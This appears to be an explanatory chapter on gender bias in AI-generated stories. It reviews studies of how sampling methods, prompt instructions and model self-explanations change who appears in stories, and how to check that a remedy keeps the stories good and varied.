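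Information can be present in a model without affecting the outcome. A classifier could probably also tell from the activations whether the prompt ended with a period, but that wouldn't show that the period made the hero brave. Even if the listener's gender does affect the story, the model may not rely on the copy of that information at the last token. As it generates each new word, it can still use the activations at "daughter", which the swap left unchanged. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore conclude only that they found no effect at the points they tested. Swapping the activations at "daughter" and "son" as well would be a useful next step.

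### When the sampling method changes who appears

The sampling method, as well as the model's probabilities, affects who appears in a model's stories. The clearest evidence comes from diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks. At each step, the model predicts a word for every blank, and the sampling method keeps some predictions and leaves the other positions blank for later.

Che and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to a story's main character being a woman before it had filled in any blanks. For a story about a manager, the diffusion model LLaDA assigned a probability of 66 percent. When LLaDA generated the stories with its default sampling method, only 21 percent of the managers were women.

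The study identifies two ways in which the method adds bias. First, it keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities. If "she" has a probability of 60 percent at some position and "he" has 40 percent, the method is more likely to discard a proposed "he", and the model may propose "she" next time. In LLaDA, this multiplied the odds of the more likely gender by about 2.3, enough to reduce the other gender's chance from 40 percent to 22 percent.

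That can't explain the managers by itself, because women were the more likely option. The other bias comes from the order of writing, because the method fills in the most probable words first, and these tend to make a male character more likely before any pronoun appears. To test this, Che and colleagues took stories written up to just before the first gendered word and completed them all in random order. They used prompts for which the model had initially given women and men similar probabilities. When the beginning was written in the default order, 69 percent of the main characters were men, compared with 49 percent when it was also written in random order.

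The imbalance grew when LLaDA generated text faster. For similar prompts, the share of men rose from 55 percent when the model filled in one token per step to 80 percent when it filled in four. A company could therefore change the gender balance in its stories just by making the model faster.

Most of the models in other story probes generate text from left to right, and for these models, sampling at temperature 1 follows their probabilities exactly. For Qwen2.5 7B, one of these models, the share of women rose only from 78.6 percent at temperature 1 to 81.7 percent when it always chose the most likely token.

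### Treating a remedy as an experiment

To test a remedy, researchers run the probe with and without it, keeping the model, prompts and number of stories the same. They should repeat every measure, including those the remedy isn't meant to change. The final test should use new prompts, because a remedy adjusted to suit one set may not work on another.

Che and colleagues compared several remedies in this way. In their own method, they first choose the main character's pronoun and place it in the blank story, then have the model write the text around it. The table shows some of the results for LLaDA. Another language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

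| Method | Distance from an even split | Change in fluency | Stories that call attention to the character's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 11.6 points | – | 0.3% |
| Instruction not to infer gender from the job | 10.6 points | −0.03 | 0.2% |
| Gender stated in the prompt | 0.4 points | −0.55 | 3.4% |
| Pronoun chosen first | 0.6 points | +0.42 | 0.3% |

Stating the gender in the prompt did the most to balance the number of women and men, but it made the writing less fluent, and more of the stories treated the character's gender as unusual. One story kept calling its character a "woman mechanic". Stating the gender also changed the wording of the stories more than putting the pronoun first did, even after the researchers removed gendered words.

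Telling the model not to infer gender led it to leave gender unstated in about half the stories. Avoiding gender can still leave women out, as the talking animals showed.

### Forbidding stereotypes

Most users can't change the sampling method, but they can add a sentence to a prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues tested two such sentences with 3,555 prompts and 23 models. The first was an instruction not to "propagate or rely on stereotypes", and the second was a request for "fairness and objectivity". The main text describes the second as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but the printed instruction doesn't mention diversity, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking for diversity would help.

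| Prompt | Associations found in at least two models | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 393 | 94 |
| Asks for fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| Forbids stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt reduced the number of associations by 17 percent, while asking for fairness made no significant difference. The fairness prompt also serves as a control, because it shows that simply adding a sentence isn't enough to produce the reduction. When the prompt forbade stereotypes, harmful associations fell by about the same percentage, but that drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

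These counts cover all 19 attributes in the study, so they don't show how much the prohibition reduced gender stereotypes. The counts might also fall because the models mentioned fewer jobs or incomes, which would leave fewer cases to test. Comparing how often each attribute was missing from the stories would help rule this out.

### Using a model's own explanations

Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, asked three models for stories about people in 25 groups of occupations, such as management. They compared three prompts:

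1. The plain prompt asked for 24 stories and told the model to give each professional a gender and an ethnicity.
2. The balanced prompt asked for equal proportions of genders and ethnicities.
3. The explanation prompt asked for equal proportions of ethnicities, and of genders *within* each ethnicity. It also included the model's own explanation of the imbalance in its earlier stories.

The researchers showed the model the distribution of its characters and asked it to explain the pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, attributed its many White and Asian managers to Western media and business stories in its training data. Dimgba and colleagues report that representation improved by 2 to 20 percent when the prompt included these explanations. Groups' shares of the characters varied by up to 4 percent between repeated runs of the same prompt, so the smallest improvements could be chance.

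The design doesn't show that the explanations caused the improvement. Unlike the second prompt, the third also asked for balance within each ethnicity, and that request alone might have caused the improvement. Testing a fourth prompt with the same request but no explanations would show whether the explanations helped.

An explanation could also help even if it were false. A model can write a plausible reason for almost any distribution, and the researchers treat the explanations as texts that reveal recurring patterns, not as evidence of human-like reasoning. One could test the explanations' accuracy by giving the model a false distribution. If it explained that distribution just as confidently, its explanations would be poor evidence of the real cause.

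Asking for 24 stories at once also makes balance easier, because the model can take earlier characters into account when choosing the next one. A parent who requests a single story wouldn't get this benefit. The stories were only one to three sentences long, and the study measured who appeared in them, not what the characters did.

### Equal numbers, unequal roles

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about somebody whose engine has died. A typical one reads:

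> "Tom's engine died. He found the loose wire and fixed it."

A developer adds an instruction to write about women and men equally often. Now many of the stories read:

> "Anna's engine died. She worried until Tom found the loose wire and fixed it."

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male main characters | 80 | 50 |
| Men who fix the engine themselves | 64 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Female main characters | 20 | 50 |
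| Women who fix the engine themselves | 8 (40%) | 20 (40%) |

The remedy has produced equal numbers of male and female main characters, but the men are still twice as likely as the women to solve their own problem. The number of stories in which a woman needs somebody else to fix her engine has risen from 12 to 30. A probe that recorded only the main character's gender would not detect either problem.

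Real models can show a similar mismatch. In the study by Xu and Wang, all six models made the woman the main character more often than the man, but five of them still described women more in terms of warmth. Gender differences in warmth were also larger in stories with both a man and a woman than in stories with only one character. A remedy tested only on single-character stories might therefore seem to work better than it does.

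### Checking quality and variety

A remedy can also reduce a measured difference by making the stories blander, so researchers should check that the stories are still fluent, complete and faithful to the prompt. They should also count refusals separately for prompts about women and prompts about men.

Variety needs its own check, given how often models repeat the same plot. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, compare stories from the same prompt by genre, style, tone and named entities, such as characters and places. For named entities, the simplest form of their score is:

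score = 1 − average share of the other stories that contain each of this story's names

Suppose one of five stories features Elara, who appears in all four of the others, and the town of Millbrook, which appears in one of them. The shares are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625, so the story scores 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. A story whose names appeared in no other story would score 1.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos use these measures to train models to write more varied stories. They reward variety only when a story meets a minimum standard of quality, because otherwise a model could score highly by writing varied nonsense. Their work isn't about gender, but a study of a remedy for gender bias could use the same rule.

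Even a successful remedy can reduce variety slightly. When Che and colleagues chose the pronoun first, the range of word pairs in the stories barely changed, but stories from the same prompt shared somewhat more of their phrasing. Checking variety separately for women and men is worthwhile because a model could meet a target of 50 heroines by repeating the same character and plot 50 times.
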